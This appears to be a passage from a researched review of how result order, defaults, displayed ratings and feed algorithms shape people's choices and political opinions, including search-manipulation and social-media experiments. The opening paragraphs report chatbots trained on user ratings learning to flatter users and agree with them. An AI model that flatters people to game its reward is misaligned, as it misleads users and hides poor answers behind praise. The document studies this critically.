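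*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in commercial use, describes more specific problems with such ratings. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a model trained to predict the rating learns to favour flattery. They also rate final answers but not clarifying questions, which favours long answers over questions. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using predicted ratings as a direct training reward. They still use them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, so the incentive remains, though it is presumably weaker.

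Paid raters don't remove the problem either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes one way it arises. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns this bias and training amplifies it. The paper proposes preventing training from increasing agreement with users' views, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. This doesn't change the raters' preference for agreement.

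*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (September 2026) changes the reward instead. Its method predicts several kinds of user behaviour over several lengths of time, whereas Han and colleagues predicted a single reaction. Developers can then see which predicted behaviour is raising a suspicious reply's reward and penalise the reply for it. They might penalise replies that earn a heart today but make the user less likely to come back next month. Somebody still has to decide which behaviours count as good, and a user who comes back every day may be well served or may have become dependent on the chatbot.

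## How order, defaults and layout change what people choose

A ranker can gain from changing its users only if its displays affect what they do. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only how the screen presents the options. Their results apply to hand-written tools as well as trained feeds.

### Why clicks on a top result prove little

The first search result usually gets the most clicks. Its position may be one reason, but search engines also try to put the best result first, and a good result would attract clicks anywhere. The **position effect** is how much an option's position in the list alone changes how often people see or choose it.

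A simple model separates place from quality:

Pr(click) = Pr(user examines that place) × appeal,

where appeal is the chance that a user clicks on the option after looking at it. Suppose option A has an appeal of 0.5 and option B has 0.4. Everyone examines the first place and half of users examine the second.

| Order | Click rate for A | Click rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.50 | 0.20 |
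| B first | 0.25 | 0.40 |

With B first, B gets more clicks than A, although A is more appealing. An operator who ranked options by raw clicks would therefore leave B on top. Users would click 0.65 times on average, instead of 0.70 with A first, but the operator would find this out only by trying the other order.

Ordinary logs can also exaggerate the effect of position. If the ranker always shows A first, the first position gets 2.5 times as many clicks as the second. Only a factor of 2 comes from the position, and the remaining factor of 1.25 comes from A being better.

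Random order removes this error. If half of users see A first and half see B first, the average click rate is 0.45 in first place and 0.225 in second, which gives the correct factor of 2. The operator can then correct other logs with this factor. For example, dividing A's click rate in second place, 0.25, by the 0.5 chance that someone looks there gives A's true appeal.

The model assumes that an option's appeal doesn't depend on its position or its neighbours, which may not be true. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) uses a related model in which position multiplies a product's attraction and the products compete for a single choice. To estimate the effect of position separately from a product's own attraction, the paper uses hotel searches whose results were shown in random order by Expedia, a travel site.

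### Swapped search results

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment that tracked students' eyes while they used Google. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007), 22 undergraduates each looked for the answers to ten questions. Some saw the normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the first ten in reverse order.

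*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. None of the students suspected tampering. The eye tracker produced usable data for 16 of them, five or six in each group.

In an earlier phase with normal results, students had looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first much more. This might only have meant that the first was better. To check, the researchers asked separate judges which result's summary looked more relevant. The table counts the pages on which the judges saw a difference between the top two:

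| Order | More relevant result | Clicked only first | Clicked only second | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |

Relevance made some difference, since students rarely chose only the second result unless it was better. But even when it was better, they more often chose only the first. Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias". The counts are small, and the significance test treats the pages as independent although they all came from a handful of students.

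Students who saw the reversed results examined more of the page and clicked lower down. Clicked results had an average position of 4.03, compared with 2.66 for normal results, and clicks per search fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Pan and colleagues found that the extra scrutiny didn't make up for the worse order. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people searched for longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the list.

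A replication with 25 German students in 2016 was more encouraging, because relevance affected clicks more than position did. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski report in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* that Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% when moved to second place and about half when moved to the bottom.

This might mean that people have become better at searching, but there are other explanations. Most of the German students were studying library science or related subjects. They also rated the results themselves after clicking, and people may rate a result more highly because they have just chosen it. The researchers consider these ratings better than those of outside judges. Both experiments suggest that the best result loses clicks when it moves down, but their results differ on whether people still tend to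 choose it.

### Hotels in random order

*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) provides a much larger test, using 166,036 Expedia hotel searches from late 2012 and early 2013. Expedia had listed the hotels in random order for about a third of the searches and in its own order for the rest.

In the random lists, hotels in the first five positions had a click rate about 6 percentage points higher than hotels below twentieth, after adjusting for differences such as price and star rating. But once users had clicked on a hotel, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. In Expedia's own lists, clicks on higher-ranked hotels led to bookings more often. Someone who saw only those lists might conclude that a high rank makes people more willing to book a hotel they have already clicked on.

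*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) studied 51,510 of the randomly ordered searches. The estimates in the March 2026 version imply that moving an average hotel from the middle of the list to the top raises its click rate by 1.8 percentage points, or about 40% of the average rate. Its chance of being booked rises by about 0.1 percentage points, or 38% of the average. The two proportions are almost equal, which fits Ursu's finding that position mainly affects whether people click on a hotel, rather than whether they book it after clicking.

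Appealing hotels gained more from being ranked higher. Moving up one place added about 0.05 percentage points to the click rate of the least appealing hotels and more than 0.2 points to that of the most appealing. The examination model predicts this pattern, because if ten more users look at an option, it gains five clicks when its appeal is 0.5 but only one when its appeal is 0.1.

Cheaper hotels also gained more from being ranked higher, so an operator who wants as many bookings as possible has some reason to put good, cheap hotels first, which also helps users. In Greminger's simulations, rankings designed for bookings, revenue or users' welfare each improved all three, compared with both a random order and Expedia's own ranking. These results depend on a model of how people search, and earlier work that used a different model on the same data found a substantial conflict between revenue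 and users' welfare.

Users might click near the top because scrolling takes effort or because they expect better hotels there. To separate these explanations, Ursu used adverts for unnamed discounted hotels. Expedia often placed one in fifth position, which pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth. Ursu argues that users had no reason to think worse of that hotel, because its order among the hotels stayed the same. Its click rate still fell by about 2 percentage points.

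This favours the effort explanation, but not decisively. The drop was only borderline significant before Ursu adjusted for other differences, and some users may have clicked on the advert, but the data don't include those clicks. Users might also judge a hotel by its place on the screen without working out which entries are adverts.

The published version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018) also attributes the effect to the effort of searching. It estimates that one place in the ranking is worth $1.92 on average, less than earlier studies found without randomizing the order. However, the data include only searches with at least one click, so they leave out people who looked at the list and gave up.

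### Posts in a feed and jobs in an app

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, ran a similar experiment with posts from the discussion site Reddit. They showed 585 people screenshots of its popular feed, each with ten posts, and asked them to pick one to three to read further. The researchers rotated the list so that different participants saw the same posts in different positions.

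A post in the bottom half of the list had about 40% lower odds of being selected than one in first place. Interest in a post's topic raised its odds by about 40%. Only 27 participants, or 4.6%, said that position had influenced them. The rest were not necessarily unaware of its influence, since they may have thought position affected what they read first rather than what they chose.

Rank had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was. Participants seem to have favoured the higher posts without thinking they were better. This preference could be stronger in a real feed, where users may never see the lower posts, or weaker, because users there don't have to pick anything.

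*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which changed the options people saw on Timee, a Japanese app for short jobs. Workers save jobs they like and are notified when employers post new shifts for them. Timee's usual recommender promoted jobs that workers were likely to save, including popular ones that rarely had shifts. The researchers changed it to promote jobs with unfilled shifts.

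In a one-month trial in Aomori prefecture, workers found more shifts through the app than expected from the trend in neighbouring Iwate, while the number of jobs they saved each day hardly changed. An operator who looked only at saved jobs would have missed the improvement. The trial compared only two prefectures, so a local change in the labour market could explain some of the increase.

### Popularity counts and displayed ratings

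When a ranker orders options by past choices, the position effect can reinforce itself. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with online music markets known as the Music Lab. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) summarises the design and reanalyses the original data.

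In each of two experiments, participants entered one of nine separate markets, all offering the same 48 unfamiliar songs. Eight markets showed how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The ninth hid these numbers and so gave a measure of each song's appeal. The first experiment arranged the songs randomly in a grid, while the second listed them by number of downloads.

Markets that showed download counts had bigger hits, and different songs became hits in different markets. Both effects were stronger when the songs were listed by downloads. In a new analysis, Hashemi and colleagues found that the earliest participants' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did, but only in the ordered lists. The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from position alone, because the top song in an ordered list also had the highest download count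 beside it.

Quality still affected which songs became popular. In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs looked like the most popular. Many songs kept their false success, but the best ones eventually recovered. A later analysis by Van de Rijt also found that songs' popularity matched their appeal more closely as downloads accumulated. This correction may be weaker for hotels than for songs, because people can sample several songs for free but usually book only one hotel.

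A displayed rating can influence how people rate a product even after they have tried it. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed people ratings that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, some of which the researchers had made too high or too low. Participants then watched a television programme or read jokes and gave their own ratings, which moved in the same direction as the altered ones. The effect depended partly on how reliable participants thought the system was.

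A high predicted rating may have made people enjoy a programme more, or it may have only changed how they described the same experience. Either way, the system's logs would contain the distorted rating. Suppose the system shows a predicted rating of 4.5 stars for a programme that a user would otherwise have given 3, and the user gives it 3.5. The prediction now looks more accurate than it was, and a model retrained on this rating would overestimate how much the user likes such programmes.

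### A map that makes some routes look shorter

The London Underground map straightens lines and evens out the gaps between stations, so a route that looks shorter than another may take longer. In *Mind the Map!* (2011), Guo compared passengers' actual routes, recorded between 1998 and 2005, with the map and with real travel times. A percentage change in a route's length on the map influenced passengers' choices about twice as much as the same percentage change in travel time. The map influenced even experienced passengers more than travel time did.

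The printed map is a clear example of steering without a motive, but the evidence is weaker than in the hotel example because nobody randomly assigned passengers different maps. Passengers might prefer routes that look short and direct because those routes are also easier to remember or have more convenient changes.

### Defaults and the dispute over nudges

A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. Ebeling and Lotz tested one with 41,952 households on a German energy supplier's website (*Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, 2015). About 7% of the contracts customers signed were green when they had to tick a box to get green electricity, compared with about 69% when the supplier had already ticked it.

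Most changes to a screen have smaller effects, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work on average. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022). The corrected average effect was *d* = 0.43, meaning that groups with and without a nudge differed by 0.43 standard deviations. If half of people would normally choose an option, this effect would raise the share to roughly 69%. Changing the structure of a choice, for example by setting a default, worked better than changing descriptions or giving reminders.

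The average may be much too high because of publication bias. Suppose a nudge really raises sign-ups by 2 percentage points, but many studies are too small to detect effects below 10 points. If journals publish mainly studies that found an effect, readers will see results that were large by luck. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias, but still concluded that nudges worked.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data with methods that estimate how many results are missing. The average fell to *d* = 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. In the example above, the share would rise from 50% to only about 52%. They added that effects varied widely, so some nudges might work even if the average was close to zero.

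The adjusted figure depends on why small studies report larger effects. Journals may have rejected small studies with weak results, in which case the average should come down. But researchers may also use small studies to test more intensive treatments, which could have larger effects. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022), Szaszi, Higney and colleagues argue that researchers should explain when and for whom nudges work, because a single average across such different treatments is not very informative.

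*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids most publication bias by including every trial that two American nudge units had run, published or not. These 126 trials covered 23 million people and raised the target behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Comparable trials in academic journals averaged 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The units mostly tested letters, emails and similar messages, so their average is a poor guide to the effect of defaults.

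The dispute should make us doubt claims that any clever wording or colour will steer users. It casts much less doubt on the hotel results, which come from tens of thousands of randomly ordered searches in a public data set that several researchers have analysed. The green electricity trial was also very large, but it covers one product at one company, and other defaults may be much weaker.

### Overlooked options, trust in the order and inertia

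A display can change what people choose because they never see an option, take its rank as evidence of quality, or don't get round to changing a preselected one. A user might reasonably accept any of these effects in some circumstances, but for different reasons.

**Overlooked options.** Nobody can inspect every hotel in a city, so it makes sense to stop after a few good ones. A user could endorse this habit, even knowing that it sometimes means missing a better hotel, if the list puts hotels that suit them near the top. They would have much less reason to endorse it if the operator sorted the list by commission. The hotel results fit this mechanism best. The Reddit results fit it too, since an item's position changed whether people picked it but not what they thought of it.

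Suppose a ranker puts the better of two results first 80% of the time, a user can pick the better one from the summaries 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the user's pick differs from the top result, the top result is better about 63% of the time, so the user does well to trust the order. If somebody changes the order so that the better result comes first only half the time, the user should follow their own judgement, which will be right in 70% of disagreements.

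The students in the Google experiment had some basis for their trust. With normal results, the judges preferred the first result on 36 of the 56 pages where they saw a difference between the top two. After the swap, they preferred it on only 28 of 64. The students still favoured first place because nobody had told them the order had changed. A user can endorse trusting a ranker with a good record, but not after its order has secretly stopped reflecting relevance.

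A displayed rating's influence on someone is harder to endorse once they have watched the programme. The rating may be the best evidence they have beforehand of whether they will enjoy it, but afterwards they know how much they did, and the system's guess adds very little.

People may keep a default because changing it is a nuisance, but some also take it as advice. In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 studies and found that defaults had a stronger effect when people saw the default option as a recommendation or as something they already had. That analysis came before the dispute over publication bias, so the average effect it reports may also be too high.

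A driver who never opens the Google Maps settings might be happy to lose a minute to save fuel, and would then have no complaint about the default. A customer who pays extra for green electricity every month without noticing the box has a better reason to object. The German trial can't show how many customers were in this position. One way to find out would be to show a third group two empty boxes and require them to choose. If about 69% picked green electricity, the pre-ticked box would mostly have saved people a click. If only 7% did, most of those who left the box ticked would probably have chosen differently if they had been required to choose.

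## Whether ranked search results and feeds change political opinions

The experiments with hotels, songs and Reddit posts measured what people picked. People can pick an article about a politician without changing their minds about the politician, so effects on opinions need separate evidence. Researchers found large effects with mock search engines, where they controlled the order of the results while people researched a political question. They found small effects or none when they changed the real social media feeds that volunteers use every day.

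### Thirty web pages in three orders

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 voters. They found that voters moved towards whichever candidate the search results favoured, and called this the **search engine manipulation effect**. Epstein (2023) later included their paper in testimony to the US Senate.

In each of the first three experiments, researchers recruited 102 people in San Diego and asked them to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2010. The researchers picked this election because Americans would know little about it. Participants read short biographies and said how they would vote. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which offered 30 real results, six to a page, before voting again.

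One group saw pages favouring Gillard first, starting with the most favourable, then neutral pages, then pages favouring Abbott. A second group saw the reverse order, and a third saw an order that favoured neither. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, so the design isolates the effect of order.

The second and third experiments disguised the bias by swapping a result near the top with one near the bottom, so that a page supporting the other candidate appeared in fourth or third place. The fourth used the stronger disguise with 2,100 people recruited online from all 50 US states. Its results were:

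| Order of results | Would vote for Gillard before searching | Would vote for Gillard afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Favours Gillard | 317 of 700 (45%) | 489 of 700 (70%) |
| Favours neither | 333 of 700 (48%) | 377 of 700 (54%) |
| Favours Abbott | 316 of 700 (45%) | 228 of 700 (33%) |

Gillard gained 6 percentage points even when the order favoured neither candidate (the middle row), perhaps because the pages made a better case for her. Compared with that group, the order favouring Gillard added about 18 points to her support, and the order favouring Abbott added about 19 to his. This is a large effect among people who knew almost nothing about either candidate.

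The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted. Each saw search results that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These voters already knew the candidates well, and the effect was much smaller.

### What a 39% shift means

Epstein and Robertson summarise the effect with a measure they call vote manipulation power. They count how many people in the biased groups prefer the candidate their results favour, before the search (*x*) and after it (*x*′), and calculate

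(*x*′ − *x*) / *x*.

In the fourth experiment, *x* was 317 + 384 = 701 and *x*′ was 489 + 472 = 961, a rise of 37.1%. Because support started out almost even, this means that the favoured candidate went from about 50 voters in 100 before the search to about 69 afterwards, not that 37% of voters changed sides. A later replication found a rise of 39%, equivalent to going from 50 voters in 100 to about 70.

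Zweig criticises the measure in *Watching the watchers*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, because it adds up the gains of rival candidates, although anyone who rigged a real ranking would favour only one of them. In the first San Diego experiment, the favoured candidates gained 15 votes in total, 14 of them for Gillard. Only 8 of the 34 people in the group shown results favouring Gillard had supported her at the start, compared with 17 in the neutral group, so some of her gain may have been a return to normal.

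Zweig also complains that Epstein and Robertson do not use the neutral groups as a baseline. The complaint is fair, but correcting for it helps their case in the large American experiment. Gillard appears to gain twice as much as Abbott, but she also gained 6 points in the neutral group. Subtracting those points makes the two effects nearly equal.

To estimate how large a winning margin a biased ranking could overturn, Epstein and Robertson multiply their measure by the share of voters who have internet access and the share of those who are undecided. If 80% of voters are online and 10% of them are undecided, an effect of 37% gives a margin of about 3 percentage points. Zweig rejects the formula because they describe the measure as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, which it isn't. She is right about the description, but the formula still gives the correct margin in a two-person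 race that starts even, since each voter who switches takes one vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The estimate also assumes, more doubtfully, that all undecided voters would do such a search and react as Americans did to two unfamiliar Australian candidates.

In India the measure was 10.6%. The favoured candidates gained 29 votes among 709 people, 16 among 688 and 32 among 753, so Zweig puts the effect at 2% to 4% of voters. She still considers an effect of that size important in a close election.

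Two much larger figures often appear in reports of the research. Epstein and Robertson say in their summary that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by "20% or more". Zweig traces this to a second calculation for India, which gives 19.8% after leaving out 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. Leaving out only those people was bound to raise the result. Epstein and Robertson argue that a search company could identify such people and not show them the biased ranking. But the researchers identified them from how they voted afterwards, which a company could not know in advance.

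The other figure, 80%, is the highest among many subgroups. Zweig places it in the Indian study, but Epstein and Robertson report it for moderate Republicans in the American online sample. Her criticism applies either way, because if researchers examine enough small groups, one of them will probably show a very large effect by chance.

### Who noticed the bias

Most participants showed no sign of noticing the order. In San Diego, the share who seemed unaware rose from 75% without a disguise to 85% with the weaker one and 100% with the stronger one. The share was 91.4% in the American online experiment and 99.5% in India.

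These figures probably overstate how well the disguises worked. Epstein and Robertson asked participants whether anything about the results had bothered them, rather than asking directly about bias, because a leading question can prompt people to claim they noticed it. They counted people as aware only if they said yes and their comments suggested bias, so someone who noticed the bias but wasn't bothered by it would count as unaware.

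They also report that noticing the bias seemed to strengthen the effect. In the American online experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0% among people who noticed the bias and by 36.3% among those who did not. They suggest that people trust search engines so much that they take a biased ranking as a sign that one candidate is better. However, only 120 people counted as aware of the bias, and the plausible range for them, 32% to 58%, includes the 36.3% for everyone else. People were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, so those who did may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

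### A replication with warning labels

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, using the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. They also tested two warnings. One was a banner above the results naming the candidate the ranking favoured, and the other added a label beside each result showing which candidate it supported.

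| Warning | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | If 50 voters in 100 supported the candidate before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | About 70 afterwards |
| Banner | 22.1% | About 61 |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | About 57 |

The labels also changed what people read. People concentrated on the top results when there were no labels. Labels let them see that the sixteenth result, halfway down the list, was the first to favor the other side, and they opened it much more often.

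In this study too, among people who saw no warning, those who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't (67.9%, compared with 36.8%). Among people shown the warning banner, the pattern reversed (16.7% for those who noticed and 23.6% for those who didn't), so awareness doesn't seem to have one fixed effect. The researchers' measure of awareness also had a weakness. It counted only 21.5% of people as aware even when a banner stated the bias. Some may not have read the banner, but most probably did.

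The researchers found that only alternating the two candidates' results removed the effect completely, and they compared this to equal-time rules for broadcasters. Such a rule would be easy to apply to 30 pages that raters had already scored for bias. It would be harder with many candidates, or with a query where most of the good pages support one side.

### Replications on other subjects

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method for three questions unrelated to elections. They asked 1,137 Americans whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number of people who held the view favoured by the search results rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%.

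In the AI experiment, 124 of the 246 people in the biased groups agreed with their results before seeing them, and 155 agreed afterwards. Results critical of AI moved people's opinions by 1.6 points on an 11-point scale, while results favouring it moved them by 0.37. The group with mixed results also became slightly more critical of AI, which explains part of the difference.

Although the question in the study's title covers "anything at all", the researchers admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the subject. They acknowledge that their conclusion applies mainly to people who haven't made up their minds. They collected the data for the first two experiments in 2016, so these are not a new test eight years after the others. Like the 2017 replication, the study came from Epstein's own group and used the same mock search engine. It makes chance an unlikely explanation for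 the original results, but it can't rule out a problem with the method that all the experiments share.

Epstein's group has also tried to explain why search rankings have such a large effect. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the correct answer is nearly always at the top. People therefore learn to trust the top result, and they keep trusting it when a question has no single correct answer. If so, a search engine's operator can use this habit to influence users' opinions.

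### Whether order or exposure does the work

A biased ranking could change opinions in two ways. People might give an argument more weight because it comes first. Or they might read more arguments from one side because they stop before they reach the other side's.

*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) tested the first explanation with five debated topics. Participants with mild opinions saw results that were balanced overall but ranked with different degrees of bias. Their attitudes changed by similar amounts whatever the order, so the researchers found no support for an effect of order itself. An exploratory analysis suggested that people instead moved towards the majority view among the results they had examined.

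This is compatible with Epstein and Robertson's findings, because their 30 search results filled five pages and few people read them all. In a version of the experiment described in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, people opened about four results on average. The first four all support one candidate in the undisguised order, while two support each candidate if the results alternate. Order could therefore change how people vote without making any page more persuasive.

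Ranking steers people in both cases, but the distinction affects the remedy. If people gave extra weight to whatever they read first, an operator would have to keep changing which side came first. If people are moved by what they read, showing them both sides early should be enough, perhaps with a short summary of each at the top.

Prominence can also matter when a search page displays a direct answer. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, studied the box above the search results that quotes an answer from one page. On questions such as school uniforms, users tended to adopt the view in the box and repeat its reasoning when explaining their own. *The Answer Bot Effect* found that an answer box added less when the results below were already biased. Adding a biased box raised the shift from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference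 that could easily be chance, although people with the box opened fewer results.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

On a real feed, people see political posts among family photos and jokes, and they return each day with opinions they already hold. Several teams of academics worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to test whether its feeds affected political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises four of these experiments, none of which found an effect on polarisation or the other political attitudes measured.

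One experiment replaced the usual feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. This did much more than reorder a fixed set of posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that it substantially changed how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less. Two other experiments removed content, reshared posts in one and political adverts in the other. The fourth, which moved posts from like-minded sources down the Facebook feed, comes closest to testing ranking alone.

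These results are evidence against the idea that any large change to a feed will quickly change people's politics, but they don't cover every change an operator could make. A chronological feed can contain as many hostile posts as an algorithmic one, and ranking like-minded sources lower doesn't select posts by how they talk about the other party.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied political posts on X that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They used a language model to find these posts. *Science* published the work in 2025 under a different title.

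The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds before they saw them. For three days it changed nothing. For the following week, it changed the feeds of the treatment groups in one of two ways:

- In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved all such posts further down the feed. It added and deleted nothing, so this is a test of ranking.
- In the other, with 529 people, it inserted such posts from other participants' feeds. This tests added content as well as position.

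The researchers measured how warmly people felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Moving the posts down made people 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group, and inserting posts made them 2.48 degrees colder. The plausible range for the first result is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

In the first experiment, people could still find the posts if they scrolled far enough, but they saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. On an endless feed, ranking a post low enough has almost the same effect as deleting it.

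About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes also affected how angry and sad people said they felt while using the feed, but had no clear effect on the emotions they reported in the survey after the experiment.

The result concerns **affective polarisation**, meaning hostility towards the other party and its supporters. Someone can feel slightly warmer towards Republicans without changing their mind about taxes, so an experiment on feelings is only indirect evidence about political opinions.

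### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In summer 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users in the United States to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. The study measured opinions on policy and current events and feelings about the political parties, and 4,965 people completed it. The algorithmic feed reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

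The experiment is unusual because Gauthier and colleagues knew which feed people had used before. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, and the experiment assigned some of them to the algorithmic feed. The rest had already been using the algorithmic feed, and about half of them were switched to the chronological one.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
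| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 (not significant) |

Each figure compares people who changed feeds with similar people who kept theirs. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

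The researchers found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional news media. The experiment can't show whether anyone intended this. It took place after Elon Musk bought the platform, but Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the feed algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, under different owners.

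### Why switching off can miss an effect

Switching off X's algorithm may not reverse any change in people's opinions that switching it on caused. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, including those of conservative activists, and that people keep following them after it is switched off.

In a hypothetical case, a user follows 40 accounts. Over two years, the algorithm shows her posts from activists, and she starts to follow ten of them. Researchers then give her a chronological feed, which still shows posts from all 50 accounts. If they compare her with a similar user who kept the algorithm, they will probably find little difference in opinion, because both now follow the activists. To measure the algorithm's whole effect, they would need to compare her with someone who had never used it.

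Opinions can also persist without any such list, just as the listener who learned to enjoy jazz through a music service still enjoys it after the service shuts down. For both reasons, the null result for Facebook and Instagram's chronological feeds shows only that removing the algorithm for a few months did little to people who had used it for years. Those years may still have affected their opinions.

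We would expect switching off the algorithm to have no effect if it had changed people's opinions permanently, but also if it had never changed them at all. The evidence that separates these explanations comes from switching the algorithm on at X, which has different users, posts and algorithms from Meta's platforms.

The results on X might also reflect differences between the users in each group. The researchers assigned feeds at random within each group, but users had chosen their own group, and those who prefer a chronological feed might react more strongly to an algorithmic one. Giving new users one feed or the other at random, then switching some of them later, would distinguish this explanation from a lasting effect.

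### Five rankings over six months

Stray and colleagues tested whether alternative rankings could reduce hostility between the parties. Their experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, covering the US presidential election, and analysed 9,386 people who had installed a browser extension. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others each got one of five alternatives:

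| Ranking | What it did to posts | Only reordered? | Detectable change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity | Yes | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | Yes | Fell by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of each party | No | No |
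| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | No | No |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources | No | Fell by 0.044 standard deviations |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, with an average reduction of about 0.03 standard deviations. This is equivalent to a 1.5-degree drop in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one. People became warmer towards the other party, but also cooler towards their own.

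The second row, where the ranking moved insults down, is the best evidence here that reordering alone can change political feelings. The first ranking also only reordered posts, moving kindness up, and had no detectable effect. The difference between the two could be due to chance, so these results don't show that only the second ranking works.

Stray and colleagues planned in advance to examine ten main outcomes and to combine all five rankings. Polarisation and time spent on the platforms changed, and people reported slightly worse experiences there. The rankings had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news. If the rankings had no effect on anything and the ten outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. Three significant results are harder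 to explain by chance, but confirming an effect this small on one index would take another large experiment.

### Why the laboratory effects are so much larger

The percentages from the search experiments can't be compared directly with degrees on a thermometer. A standard conversion puts the votes on roughly the same scale as the feed experiments:

| Experiment | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
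| Search results about Australia, American voters | About 0.43 |
| Search results about India, Indian voters | About 0.09 |
| Switching on X's algorithm | 0.12 |
| Five alternative rankings, combined | 0.03 |

The first two figures are approximate conversions, and the experiments measured different things. Still, the Indian result is closer to those of the feed experiments than to the American one, although both search experiments used the same kind of mock search engine and one-sided results. This suggests that much of the difference depends on who the participants are and what they are asked about. The Americans rated their familiarity with the Australian candidates at about 2 out of 10, while the Indians rated theirs at about 8. Fifteen minutes of reading can provide most of what an American knows about Tony Abbott, but it adds little to what an Indian voter already knows about Narendra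 Modi.

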